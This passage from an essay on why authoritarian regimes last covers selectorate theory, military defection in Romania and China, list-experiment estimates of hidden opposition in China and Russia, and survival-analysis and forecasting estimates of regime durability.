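Insiders who could remove a dictator often keep him for decades. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, offers selectorate theory as an explanation. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could therefore become one of his essential supporters. The winning coalition, *W*, is the group within the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in office. In a one-party state, *S* might be all the party's members, and *W* a few hundred senior officials and generals.

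A leader can spend money on public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water, or on private rewards for his coalition. Keeping a coalition happy with private rewards costs more as the coalition grows, so the theory predicts better public services where *W* is large.

Members' loyalty depends on what they expect from a rival. He can promise to reward anyone who helps him into office, but nothing binds him to that promise, and once in office he can build his coalition from anyone in the selectorate. In the simplest version of the theory, a member who defects has a *W*/*S* chance of belonging to the new coalition.

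Suppose three rulers each spend $100 million a year on private rewards, and their coalition members look ten years ahead. A member who stays loyal receives her share every year. If she defects, she can expect only *W*/*S* of that amount.

| Type of regime | *S* | *W* | *W*/*S* | Ten years' rewards if she stays | Expected rewards if she defects | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass party | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $990,000 |
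| Military junta | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Broad electorate | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The party official and the junta's officer receive the same rewards, but the official has almost twice as much to lose, because thousands of other party members could take her place. A rival who wanted to compensate the whole coalition in advance would have to find

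*T* × *B* × (1 − *W*/*S*)

where *B* is the ruler's yearly spending on rewards and *T* is the number of years. That comes to $990 million for the party and $500 million for either of the others. A ruler is therefore safest with a small coalition drawn from a very large selectorate. This may be one reason why dictators bother with mass parties and rigged elections, since both remind insiders how many people could replace them.

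The weakest assumption is that a new ruler chooses his coalition at random. A colonel whose tanks surround the palace can demand a good post, and an ordinary party member could not easily replace him. The theory is also hard to test. For most dictatorships, nobody can say with confidence whether *W* is 50 people or 5,000. The theory's estimates of *W* come from general indicators of how open a country's politics is, which are close to ordinary measures of democracy. In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that many of the original results disappear once researchers control properly for democracy.

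Later work by selectorate theorists gives the wider public a larger role. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimated leaders' risks of revolution and of a coup, and argued that leaders change institutions to reduce the greater threat, liberalising when it comes from the masses and concentrating power when it comes from insiders. If this is right, public opinion can change how a country is governed without any protest, as long as the ruler thinks an uprising is possible.

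### When soldiers refuse orders

Many successful uprisings involve both the public and insiders, because crowds win when the soldiers facing them stop obeying. A soldier may refuse because he sympathises with the protesters, has relatives among them, or expects the government to lose and wants to be on the winning side. Each officer therefore has the problem Przeworski described for members of a ruling bloc, since he will probably be court-martialled if he refuses alone but may be a hero if enough others refuse too. A large protest can change all the officers' expectations at once.

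In December 1989, the Romanian army at first obeyed the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and soldiers and police shot protesters in the town of Timișoara. Ceaușescu then called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the unrest, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. As Svolik recounts, he promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to clear the streets, but protests spread across the country and the army refused to keep using force. The defence minister had died of a gunshot wound on the morning of 22 December, and many soldiers believed that Ceaușescu had ordered his death. General Victor Stănculescu, who had helped organise the repression in Timișoara and then had his leg put in plaster in the hope of avoiding further duty, took charge and sent the troops back to barracks. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on 25 December.

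Six months earlier, the Chinese army had obeyed orders to use force against crowds in Beijing. When the government declared martial law in the city on 20 May 1989, residents surrounded the army's trucks and argued with the soldiers, who had no orders to shoot and soon withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city and later went to prison. His refusal did not spread. The Party's leaders replaced him, brought in units from many parts of the country, and kept the troops away from uncensored news. On the night of 3 June these units, including Xu's old army, shot their way through the crowds towards Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

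Soldiers decided the outcome in both countries, but the public influenced their decision. Romanian troops could suppress one town, but may have doubted that they could suppress every town. They also had more reason to expect defeat, since Communist governments had just lost control of East Germany and Czechoslovakia, whereas Chinese officers in June had seen nothing similar. Deng Xiaoping had already sidelined the party leader who opposed martial law, so Chinese officers had no obvious rival to turn to. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. It is also hard to find out what officers were thinking, because after a revolution they have good reason to exaggerate their reluctance to shoot. Many Tunisians believed in 2011 that General Rachid Ammar had defied an order to fire on protesters, but later accounts disputed whether anyone had given him that order.

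The peace researcher Johan Galtung objected to Sharp that refusing to cooperate hurts a ruler only if he needs the people who refuse, which helps explain the failures. People he doesn't need have to win over a group he does need. In Bahrain most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, while the security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni and included many recruits from Pakistan, Yemen and other countries. These men had few relatives in the crowd and owed their jobs, and in some cases their citizenship, to the monarchy. In March 2011 Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 troops to support them. The protests drew a larger share of the population than almost any other movement on record, but the protesters had little influence over the security forces and would have had none over AI systems doing the same work.

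## What surveys can show about support and fear

What protesters and soldiers do in a crisis depends partly on opinions they had kept to themselves. If Kuran is right, the high approval ratings in Chinese and Russian polls include some preference falsification, and researchers have tried to measure how much.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor 2020) argues that a person misreports her opinion in a survey only when four conditions hold: she has somebody in mind who might care about her answer, she thinks that person could find it out, she thinks she knows which answer that person wants, and she expects to suffer if she gives a different one. All four would hold for a respondent who suspected that the polling company passed its records to the secret police. If the pollsters could convince her that nobody would ever learn her answer, she could answer honestly without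 fear of punishment.

### How a list experiment works

List experiments, like the one Buckley and colleagues ran in Russia, try to give people this assurance by asking only how many items on a list they agree with. Suppose a polling company randomly divides 2,000 people into two equal groups. The control group reads three harmless statements: "I enjoy football", "I want to live in the countryside" and "Schools set too much homework". The treatment group reads the same three and also "I support the government". The bookkeeper, in the treatment group, agrees with the statements about football and the countryside but opposes the government. She answers "two", and the interviewer can't tell whether the government is one of them.

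The company can still estimate support across the whole population. Suppose people in the control group agree with 1.90 statements on average, and people in the treatment group with 2.55. Because people were assigned to the lists at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.65 must then come from the statement about the government, which implies that 65 per cent of people agree with it. If 92 per cent say they support the government when an interviewer asks them directly, about 27 per cent of the population seem to be pretending to support it.

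This estimate is much less precise than an ordinary poll. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.9² / 1,000 + 0.9² / 1,000) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 points either way, so support could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 73 per cent. The margin for the direct question is only about 1 point. Only half the sample reads the sensitive statement in a list experiment, and people's varied opinions on football and homework add noise.

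Blair and colleagues calculate that list experiments typically have about 14 times the variance of direct questions, so a list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. A small list experiment can therefore be less accurate than a direct question that some people answer dishonestly. With 1,000 people, a list experiment is the better choice only if dishonest answers shift the direct result by more than 5.6 points, according to the article's published corrections, *Errata*. Of the 264 list experiments they examined, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

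The method also doesn't protect people who agree with everything or nothing. If the bookkeeper disliked football and the countryside and had no view on homework, she would have to answer "none", which would reveal that she doesn't support the government. Researchers try to choose items that make such answers rare. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked people in China how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Most people trust somebody on that list, and few trust drug users.

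### Why a list can give too low a figure

As a list gets longer, people tend to miss some of the statements they agree with, which researchers call artificial deflation. The treatment group has the longer list, so the effect is larger there and makes support look lower than it is. Researchers can check for this with a placebo list, in which the added statement is one that nobody has a reason to lie about.

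Suppose 60 per cent of people in the same imaginary country say they admire a long-dead foreign president, but a list experiment puts the figure at 51 per cent. Since nobody is afraid to say what they think of him, the list evidently underestimates his support by 9 points. If the list about the government has the same error, true support is 74 per cent, and the estimated share of people who are pretending falls from 27 to 18 per cent. This placebo list has its own 8-point margin of error, which raises the combined margin to about 11 points, so the share could be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent. If the placebo list had instead been 22 points too low, the remaining gap would be only 5 points, which is within the margin of error, and the researchers could not rule out that everyone had been honest.

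### Estimates for China

The lowest estimates of support for the Chinese leadership come from political scientists at the University of Southern California. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 more that November, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. When asked directly in June, 94 per cent said they supported Xi Jinping, 91 per cent said the government worked for the people, and 86 per cent said China's system of government was the best for the country. Estimates from list experiments on the same statements were 25 to 35 points lower. The article gives the average gap as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another, without explaining the difference.

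Other researchers have found smaller gaps. In 2012–13 the political scientist Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey. Nicholson and Huang compare his results with those from their own online survey of 1,602 people in spring 2018. Some of the percentages in the table are approximate.

| Survey | Statement | Direct | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13, face to face | Trust in the central government | 92 | 88 |
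| Nicholson and Huang, 2018, online | Trust in the central government | 90 | 77 |
| | Trust in local government | 72 | 67 |
| | Support for removing the presidential term limit | 60 | 37 |
| Southern California team, 2020, online | Support for Xi Jinping | 94 | 65–70 |
| | The government works for the people | 90–94 | 65 |
| | China's system of government is best | 85–89 | just over 50 |

Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018) reports four more list experiments, run online in China, which found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang report that a later version of the work found a gap of 25 points for confidence in the central government.

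Tang found the smallest gap, 4 points, and his is the only one of these surveys with a nationally representative sample. The Southern California team think his lists did too little to hide people's answers. The lists included statements that someone else could check, such as whether a person went to a sports match every week, and interviewers in such surveys have noticed people counting items on their fingers. Nicholson and Huang suggest that the subject had also become more sensitive by 2018. Either explanation could be right, since the surveys differ in year, method and sample.

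The Southern California researchers call their range of 50 to 70 per cent an upper bound, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. They point out that support was lowest for the mildest statement, the one about the system of government, which may mean that some people still did not dare to leave Xi out of their count. But people also agreed with that statement less often when asked directly, so they may like Xi better than the system. Artificial deflation would make the estimates too low, and their article does not mention a placebo list. The range is better read as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

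Their finding about fear is stronger, because undercounting would make fear look rarer than it is. In June, 64 per cent of people said they would not join a protest against the government. When asked why, 92 per cent of this group said they supported the government's policies and only 8 per cent said they feared the consequences. In the list experiment, about 40 per cent agreed that fear would keep them from protesting.

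Careless answers could account for part of this increase. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, and the difference looks like 50 per cent agreement with the added statement, whatever it is. If a fifth of respondents had answered this way, a true figure of 8 per cent would have come out at about 16 per cent. About three quarters would have had to answer at random to produce 40 per cent, which is hard to believe, particularly since the researchers excluded the people who finished the survey fastest. Even if 40 per cent is not exactly right, fear evidently keeps many more Chinese people from protesting than will say so.

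People also exaggerate for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang measured how much each person generally adjusts her behaviour to make a good impression. People who do this a lot exaggerated their trust in the central government more than others did, so some of the gap may come from good manners, or from a sense that decent people respect the government. This trait made no difference to answers about the presidential term limit, which the government had abolished only weeks earlier. Nicholson and Huang attribute the 23-point gap there mainly to fear. They also argue that people who were willing to reject the change when a list hid their individual answers were probably sincere when they expressed trust in the central government on another list.

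Blair and colleagues pooled the 21 list experiments they found on support for autocratic governments and estimated that direct questions overstate that support by 14 points on average. The results vary so much that they would expect the gap in a new study to fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points only half the time. In 13 experiments on criticism of such governments, direct questions understated it by 8 points on average. If people hide criticism as much as they exaggerate support, and list experiments underestimate both by the same amount (deflation), the two averages imply that people misreport their views by 11 points and that deflation is 3 points. This calculation is rough because the two sets of studies come from different places and both averages are uncertain. But it suggests that deflation explains some of the 14 points and probably not most.

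### Estimates for Russia

Placebo lists have mattered most in research on Putin. For *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017), the Levada Center interviewed about 1,600 people in each of two surveys, in January and March 2015, about a year after Russia annexed Crimea. Some people said how many of three party leaders they supported, and others did the same for a list that also included Putin. In January the averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which implies 81 per cent support for Putin, close to the 86 per cent who supported him when asked directly. Replacing the party leaders with Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin gave almost the same result. The researchers concluded that his popularity was largely sincere.

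By late 2020, Putin's approval had fallen and dissent had become more dangerous. Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny that August, and police arrested him when he returned in January 2021. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, repeated the experiments during this period and again in June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their placebos were Fidel Castro, Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had been the Communist candidate for president. The last column of the table shows how many points lower the list estimate was than the direct answer for each of these men.

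| Survey | Putin, direct (%) | Putin, list (%) | Gap for placebo figures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 86 | 79–81 | none used |
| March 2015 | 88 | 79–80 | Castro 9 |
| November 2020 | 63 | 50–54 | none used |
| February 2021 | 63 | 40 | none used |
| March 2021 | 63 | 40–44 | Castro 22 |
| June 2021 | 69 | 46–48 | Brezhnev 22, Grudinin 12 |
| June 2022, lists of politicians | 84 | 63 | Castro 14 |
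| June 2022, lists of statements | 84 | 55 | Castro 31 |

By 2021 the gap between direct answers and list estimates had grown for Castro, one of the placebos, as well as for Putin. Castro's gap was 22 points, though few Russians can have been afraid to give an opinion of him. Adding 22 points to the list estimates of Putin's support for March 2021 gives 62 to 66 per cent, close to the direct answer of 63. Without the placebos, the list estimates would have suggested that fewer than half of Russians supported him.

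The results for Navalny also suggest that the lists undercounted support. In early 2021, 20 to 22 per cent of people said directly that they supported him, and the estimates from the lists were 15 to 23 per cent. If the lists were accurate, Russians were open about their views of a man the government had just jailed but hid their opinions of Castro and Brezhnev. Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that the lists undercounted support for everyone, in which case Navalny had more supporters than either method showed. They conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they say they cannot be definitive.

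Their argument implies that some Russians lied about politics. If many people hid their support for Navalny, some of them probably falsely claimed to support Putin. There may have been too few of them for such imprecise lists to detect, and Frye and colleagues accept that the direct answers may be somewhat biased.

Nobody has explained why the list experiments gave so much lower estimates after 2015. Carelessness cannot be the whole reason, because random answers would have raised the estimate for Grudinin towards 50 per cent, whereas the list lowered it from 30 to 18. Interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, but Frye and colleagues don't know why this would matter. They also note that the online list experiment by Buckley and colleagues overestimated Putin's support. So the Russian corrections, which come from in-person interviews, can't simply be applied to online surveys in China.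 The Southern California team's claim that people in China falsify their preferences nearly three times as much as Russians relies on the 2015 results, but the uncorrected gaps in Russia in 2021 were not much smaller than the Chinese ones.

### Critics of the Russian polls

The sociologist Grigory Yudin rejects the conclusion that Putin's support is real. In IStories' *Is Putin's Popular Support Real* (2024), he argues that nothing justifies treating answers to a direct question as true and answers to a list question as distorted. He asks in what sense a person supports Putin if she forgets to count him when she sees his name among four. He also thinks Russians hear a question about Putin as a demand to show loyalty, which makes it meaningless to ask how many "really" support him.

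Yudin doesn't offer a lower figure. People also forgot Castro and Brezhnev, so forgetting is not a sign of hidden opposition. But his objection shows that the two methods may measure different things. The list may capture people whose support comes readily to mind, while the direct question may also capture people who say yes because they have no strong reason to say no. If so, roughly 40 to 50 per cent of Russians firmly supported Putin in 2021, and most of his other apparent supporters were closer to indifferent.

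Other specialists quoted by IStories defend the polls. Margarita Zavadskaya, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, says her team's telephone and online surveys give similar results and show no mass falsification. Denis Volkov, director of the Levada Center, says people did not become much harder to reach after the invasion, and that only two to seven people in a sample of more than a thousand break off an interview when the questions turn to Ukraine. A sociologist from the Public Sociology Laboratory, a Russian research group, accepts that people may sincerely choose Putin but wonders whether they are satisfied with him or afraid of something worse.

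A list experiment can't correct for people who refuse to be interviewed. In June 2022 only 43 per cent of the people whom Levada's interviewers approached took part. If 84 per cent of those who took part supported Putin but only 60 per cent of those who refused did (a hypothetical figure), his support in the whole population would have been about 70 per cent. Volkov cites steady refusal rates, which give some reason to trust the trends in polls, but they don't show that people who refuse think like those who answer.

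### Skipping the question

Someone who is afraid to criticise the government and unwilling to praise it can also say "don't know". Two political scientists used this to compare self-censorship in 59 surveys of autocracies from the World Values Survey. Their index, in percentage points, is the average share of people who skipped three questions about their government (confidence in it, democracy and human rights) minus the average share who skipped three safer questions (trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television). The subtraction allows for people who skip questions because they have no opinion or don't understand them.

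The index averaged 2.2 points in autocracies and 1.4 in full democracies, a small difference. China had some of the highest scores in 2001, 2007 and 2012, while Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe had scores similar to those of democracies. Scores were 2 to 4 points lower where the ruler had to win an election, even an unfair one, but more repressive governments did not reliably have higher scores. The researchers took these results as a reason to doubt that people throughout the autocratic world pretend to like governments they despise.

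That inference is weak because a frightened person who knows the safe answer can give it, as Shamaileh assumed in his study of Sudan. The countries where people probably have most to fear, such as North Korea, are also missing because their governments do not allow such surveys.

People may also skip questions for reasons unrelated to fear. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, compared earlier studies of China and found that poorer, rural and less educated people were more likely to skip sensitive questions, whereas richer, urban and better educated people were more likely to answer them dishonestly. They suggest that many people who skip these questions do not know enough to answer them. For example, a villager might skip a question about whether her country is democratic because she has never thought about it.

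Researchers have also tried to measure attitudes that people can't easily control. Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, in *In Government We Trust*, used a computer test that times how quickly people match words for the government with good or bad words. They found that people in China tended to trust the government by this measure, but the results were unrelated to the trust people expressed when asked. The Southern California team object that people may worry about surveillance during this test too. They add that someone who has spent her life learning to speak well of the government may do so quickly out of fear.

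### Who exaggerates, and why it matters

Researchers disagree about who hides opposition in China. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. In the Southern California list experiments, university graduates were more supportive than people with little schooling, and opposition was about as common in cities as in the countryside. In the same experiments, estimated support for Xi was about 20 points higher among Han Chinese than among ethnic minorities, although the minorities had sounded more supportive when asked directly. This fits the harsher repression of minorities. But Blair and colleagues calculated that a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeds 20 points, so most of these comparisons are uncertain.

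If some groups exaggerate their support more than others, surveys can distort explanations of why people support a government. Suppose that a welfare scheme has no effect on trust, and 60 per cent of people trust county officials whether or not they receive it. If three in ten of the recipients who distrust officials claim to trust them, but only one in ten of the distrustful non-recipients do, a direct poll will show 72 per cent trust among recipients and 64 per cent among non-recipients. The scheme will seem to have raised trust by 8 percentage points.

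Li and colleagues think something like this has happened in research on China. They used two nationally representative surveys from 2014 and 2015 to compare answers to a direct question about trust in county officials with the results of a list experiment on the same subject. People who had benefited from the expansion of welfare reported more trust when asked directly, but this relationship disappeared or reversed in the list experiment.

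This weakens the case that the Chinese government has earned support through better services but doesn't refute it, because the Ash Center surveys asked about satisfaction rather than trust. A relationship can also disappear in a list experiment because the data are too noisy, although noise is a less convincing explanation where the relationship reversed.

### Opinions and actions

Estimates of support vary widely, but even the lowest for China put support for the system of government at about half the population. In Russia, most people appear to have supported Putin in 2021 and 2022, once the estimates are corrected for artificial deflation. Support on this scale can't all be pretence. However, the figure of more than 90 per cent for China is probably too high, and many people there are afraid to protest.

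These surveys don't show what people would do in a crisis. In the Southern California survey of June 2020, 22 per cent of people said they would be willing to protest against the government or join a "collective walk", a common euphemism for a protest. That share would be more than 200 million adults. In November 2022, after a fire in a locked-down city killed ten people, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. These were the boldest protests in China for decades, but the crowds numbered in the thousands, so most people who had said they were willing to protest must have stayed at home.

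Supporters are equally hard to predict. Putin's approval was above 80 per cent in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, seized the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. No large crowds came out to defend the president, and some people in Rostov cheered the mercenaries as they left. The mutiny lasted only a day, so few Russians had to choose a side, and Putin could not have told from his ratings what they would have done if it had gone on for a week.

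## How the durability of authoritarian rule is assessed

To estimate how long a government will last, political scientists usually start by looking at what happened to other governments of the same kind, because approval ratings are a poor guide. They use survival analysis, which statisticians developed largely to study deaths among patients. Its basic measure is the hazard rate, the probability that a regime that has lasted until now will fall within the next year.

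### The arithmetic of survival

Researchers estimate an average hazard rate by dividing the number of regimes that fell by the total number of years that all the regimes were in power. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists 280 autocratic regimes that ruled countries of more than a million people between 1946 and 2010, for a combined 4,587 years. If all of them had fallen by the end of that period, the hazard would have been 6.1 per cent a year. Some were still in power, so the true average is lower, and 5 per cent is a reasonable round number.

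If the hazard *h* is the same every year, a regime's chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ

If a regime has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, the probability that it survives falls to one half after about 13.5 years, which is its median life. Small changes in the annual risk make a large difference to survival over long periods.

| Yearly hazard | Median life | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
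|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5 years | 0.1% | about 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 8% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 2% | 34 years | 36% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.07% | 990 years | 97% | 93% | 50% |

To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime needs an annual risk of falling of about 0.07 per cent, roughly a seventieth of the ordinary rate. If all 280 regimes had faced that risk, only about three would have fallen between 1946 and 2010.

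### Why length of rule misleads

The hazard usually falls as regimes age, but this may be because weak regimes fall early, not because time strengthens the survivors. Suppose 100 regimes take power in the same year. Fifty are fragile, with an annual hazard of 20 per cent, and fifty are sturdy, with an annual hazard of 2 per cent. Eleven fall in the first year. After ten years about 5 fragile and 41 sturdy regimes remain, and the hazard for the whole group is 4 per cent. After twenty years it is 2.3 per cent, although no regime has become stronger. A falling hazard is therefore not proof that subjects grow used to their rulers, as Hume thought they did with conquering dynasties.

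One regime's long survival is also compatible with a wide range of underlying risks. A regime with a 7 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 1 in 18 chance of lasting 40 years, so some of several hundred such regimes would be expected to last that long by luck. Long-lived regimes are also not always independent evidence of stability. The Communist governments of Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany each ruled for about four decades, or 160 years in total, but they all relied on the same Soviet troops and lost their hold on power within months of one another.

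Estimates of durability also depend on what a researcher counts as the end of a regime. When Islamists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from his inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Iran, by contrast, has been an autocracy throughout its independent history, but clerics replaced the monarchy in 1979 and arrested most of the Shah's senior officials. Geddes and colleagues therefore define a regime by the rules, often informal, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them. They find that regimes outlive the fall of a dictator about half the time. The average dictator lasts about seven years before somebody ousts him, and the average regime lasts about twice as long. Counting every change of leader as the end of a regime makes autocracies look much too fragile, while counting only changes to democracy makes them look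 about twice as durable as they are, because a new autocracy follows more than half of all breakdowns.

Whether a study tracks individual dictatorships or unbroken periods of autocracy can reverse its findings. Przeworski and his co-authors once concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that the data recorded only unbroken periods of autocracy of any kind, so a crisis that replaced one dictatorship with another would not have shown up.

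### Parties, soldiers and strongmen

Military regimes have a hazard of about 13 per cent a year in these data, and monarchies about 2 per cent. In 1999 Barbara Geddes, using the classification from which the later data set was developed, found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personalist regimes about 15 and one-party regimes about 23. In a personalist regime, one man, who may be a military officer, controls appointments and policy with little restraint from a party or other officers.

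Geddes explained these differences by what the ruler's allies stand to lose. Many officers care more about the unity of the army than about governing, and they can return to barracks and keep their careers, so a serious quarrel among them may end military rule. Party politicians have no such career to return to. As Kailitz summarises her argument, rival factions of a ruling party are always better off together, so the losers in a quarrel usually accept a smaller share. A strongman's allies also have reason to stay with him, but their regime depends on his health, judgement and ability to pay them.

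How dictators fare after losing power also affects how hard they fight to keep it. Once out of office, 69 per cent of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. When a regime gives way to democracy, a dominant-party leader has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding all three, and a personalist leader has a 36 per cent chance. Geddes and colleagues think this is why personalist leaders seldom negotiate their departure.

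It is harder to show that ruling parties cause the longer survival of regimes that have them, because a ruler who is already secure may find it easier to build a party. Parties may prolong a regime by protecting the ruler's allies from him. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Beatriz Magaloni argues that regular multiparty elections strengthen the ruling party relative to the dictator. If he needs the party to win elections, his promises to share power are easier to believe, and ambitious officials have less reason to plot against him.

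*Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, explains why some party regimes last much longer than others. Levitsky and Way studied 20 autocracies that came to power through violent social revolutions since 1900, including those in Russia, China, Vietnam and Cuba. They found that 71 per cent survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19 per cent of other autocracies. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, it would be about 1.1 per cent a year for the revolutionary autocracies and 5.4 per cent for the others.

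Levitsky and Way argue that the conflict after the revolution matters most. Revolutionaries who seize land, attack the church or threaten neighbouring countries provoke civil wars and invasions. Some regimes fall at this point, as the Khmer Rouge did when Vietnam drove them out of power in Cambodia after only four years. Those that survive come out of the war with a party whose members see any defection as treason, and with an army and police that the revolutionaries built and fully control. They have also destroyed the landlords, churches and old armies around which an opposition could form. Fidel Castro's government, for example, faced an American-backed invasion two years after taking power and never faced a serious coup attempt afterwards. More moderate revolutionaries make fewer enemies and end up with weaker institutions.

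Twenty cases is a small sample, and the wars removed weaker regimes early, much as time did in the example of the 100 regimes. But Levitsky and Way include the early failures in their count, so the removal of weaker regimes can't explain the whole difference. Their explanation also implies that the advantage should fade as the generation that fought the war dies.

### Conditions that raise or lower the risk

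Governments can cause recessions as well as suffer from them, so it is hard to isolate the effect of an economic crisis on a regime's survival. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone used rainfall, which affects African harvests but is outside any government's control. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011), they estimated that a temporary 1 per cent fall in income raised the probability of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. That is large compared with an ordinary risk of 5 per cent. The estimate may not apply to countries that depend less on farming, and it excludes dictators who were replaced by other dictators.

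There is no comparable estimate for the effect of repression. It frightens some people and enrages others, as the shootings in Bangladesh did. In a review of the research, *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), Christian Davenport found studies in which repression reduced later dissent, increased it, did each in turn, or had no effect. The effect probably depends on whether the security forces can sustain the repression and whether people already have a way to organise.

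The cohesion of the ruling group appears to matter a great deal, because insiders carried out about two thirds of the forced exits in Svolik's count. But researchers can seldom observe cohesion before it fails, and mostly infer it from the type of regime. The closest they have to a measure is the difference in durability between military regimes and the rest.

Authoritarian regimes usually survive a leader's death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. Insiders often see a natural death coming and can agree on a successor. A sudden death may threaten the regime more. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassinations with failed attempts, reasoning that luck largely decides whether an attempt succeeds. They found that a transition to democracy was 13 percentage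 points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt.

Foreign examples can encourage revolt, as they did in 1989 and 2011, but seeing a richer country does not reliably turn people against their own government. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but those around Dresden were out of range. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) and found that access to West German television made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime, perhaps because the programmes offered an escape from dull evenings.

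### The record of forecasts

In August 1978, five months before the Shah fled, a CIA assessment stated that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a prerevolutionary situation". The agency later asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out what had gone wrong. He concluded that analysts had expected the Shah to use force if the danger became serious, so they took his restraint as a sign that it wasn't, and nothing could prove them wrong until it was too late.

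A few people foresaw the end of Soviet rule, often for reasons that were wrong or incomplete. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in 1970 whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and expected a war with China to destroy it. The French demographer Emmanuel Todd predicted its fall in 1976, partly because infant mortality was rising. Both saw weaknesses that most specialists missed, but neither could say when those weaknesses would matter. Others had been predicting the collapse since 1917, and a forecast repeated for long enough has a good chance of eventually being right.

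The best-known statistical model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics whom the CIA has funded since the 1990s. Jack Goldstone and colleagues described it in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). It uses four factors: the type of political system, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. The model was more than 80 per cent accurate in distinguishing countries that would become unstable within two years from similar countries that would not. In a test on 1995 to 2004, 18 of 21 outbreaks of instability occurred in countries that the model ranked in the top fifth for risk.

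This is a good result, but it does not mean that the model can reliably predict a revolution. Suppose that 3 of 160 countries will become unstable in a given year, and that a model flags 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. It will flag two or three of the right countries and about 31 of the wrong ones. A flagged country is about 15 times as likely to become unstable as an unflagged one, but its chance of doing so that year is only about 7 per cent. Syria belonged near the top of any such ranking from 2011, but an analyst who predicted Assad's fall every January from then on would have been wrong thirteen times before the prediction came true.

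The factors that make a country fragile mostly change slowly. Infant mortality, for example, is about the same in June as in December, so analysts can't use it to predict which of those months a crowd will form in. The timing depends on events such as a shooting, a rumour in the barracks or, in Kuran's society of ten, one insult to one person.

The task force's model also does not predict whether authoritarian rule will last. Its definition of instability covers civil wars, mass killings, state collapse and moves away from democracy, but not a dictatorship's peaceful transition to democracy, such as East Germany's.

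More recent systems are similarly specialised. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run ViEWS, which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. CoupCast estimated the monthly risk of a coup in each country, and V-Dem researchers have estimated the risk that a country will become markedly less democratic within two years. These systems rank countries and update their rankings more often than the older model did, but none forecasts the fall of autocracies in general. Human forecasters can take account of rumours and quarrels that statistical models leave out, though mainly over short periods. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts over decades, so a claim that a regime will last that long has to rest on reasoning about the regime's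 weaknesses.

### Whether succession undid the communist regimes

*The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in a book on global catastrophes, examines the most extreme dictatorships, those that tried to remake their subjects as willing servants. The main ones were short-lived, and Caplan asked whether this was inherent in such regimes or an accident. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China moderated their rule after Stalin and Mao died, and the Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991.

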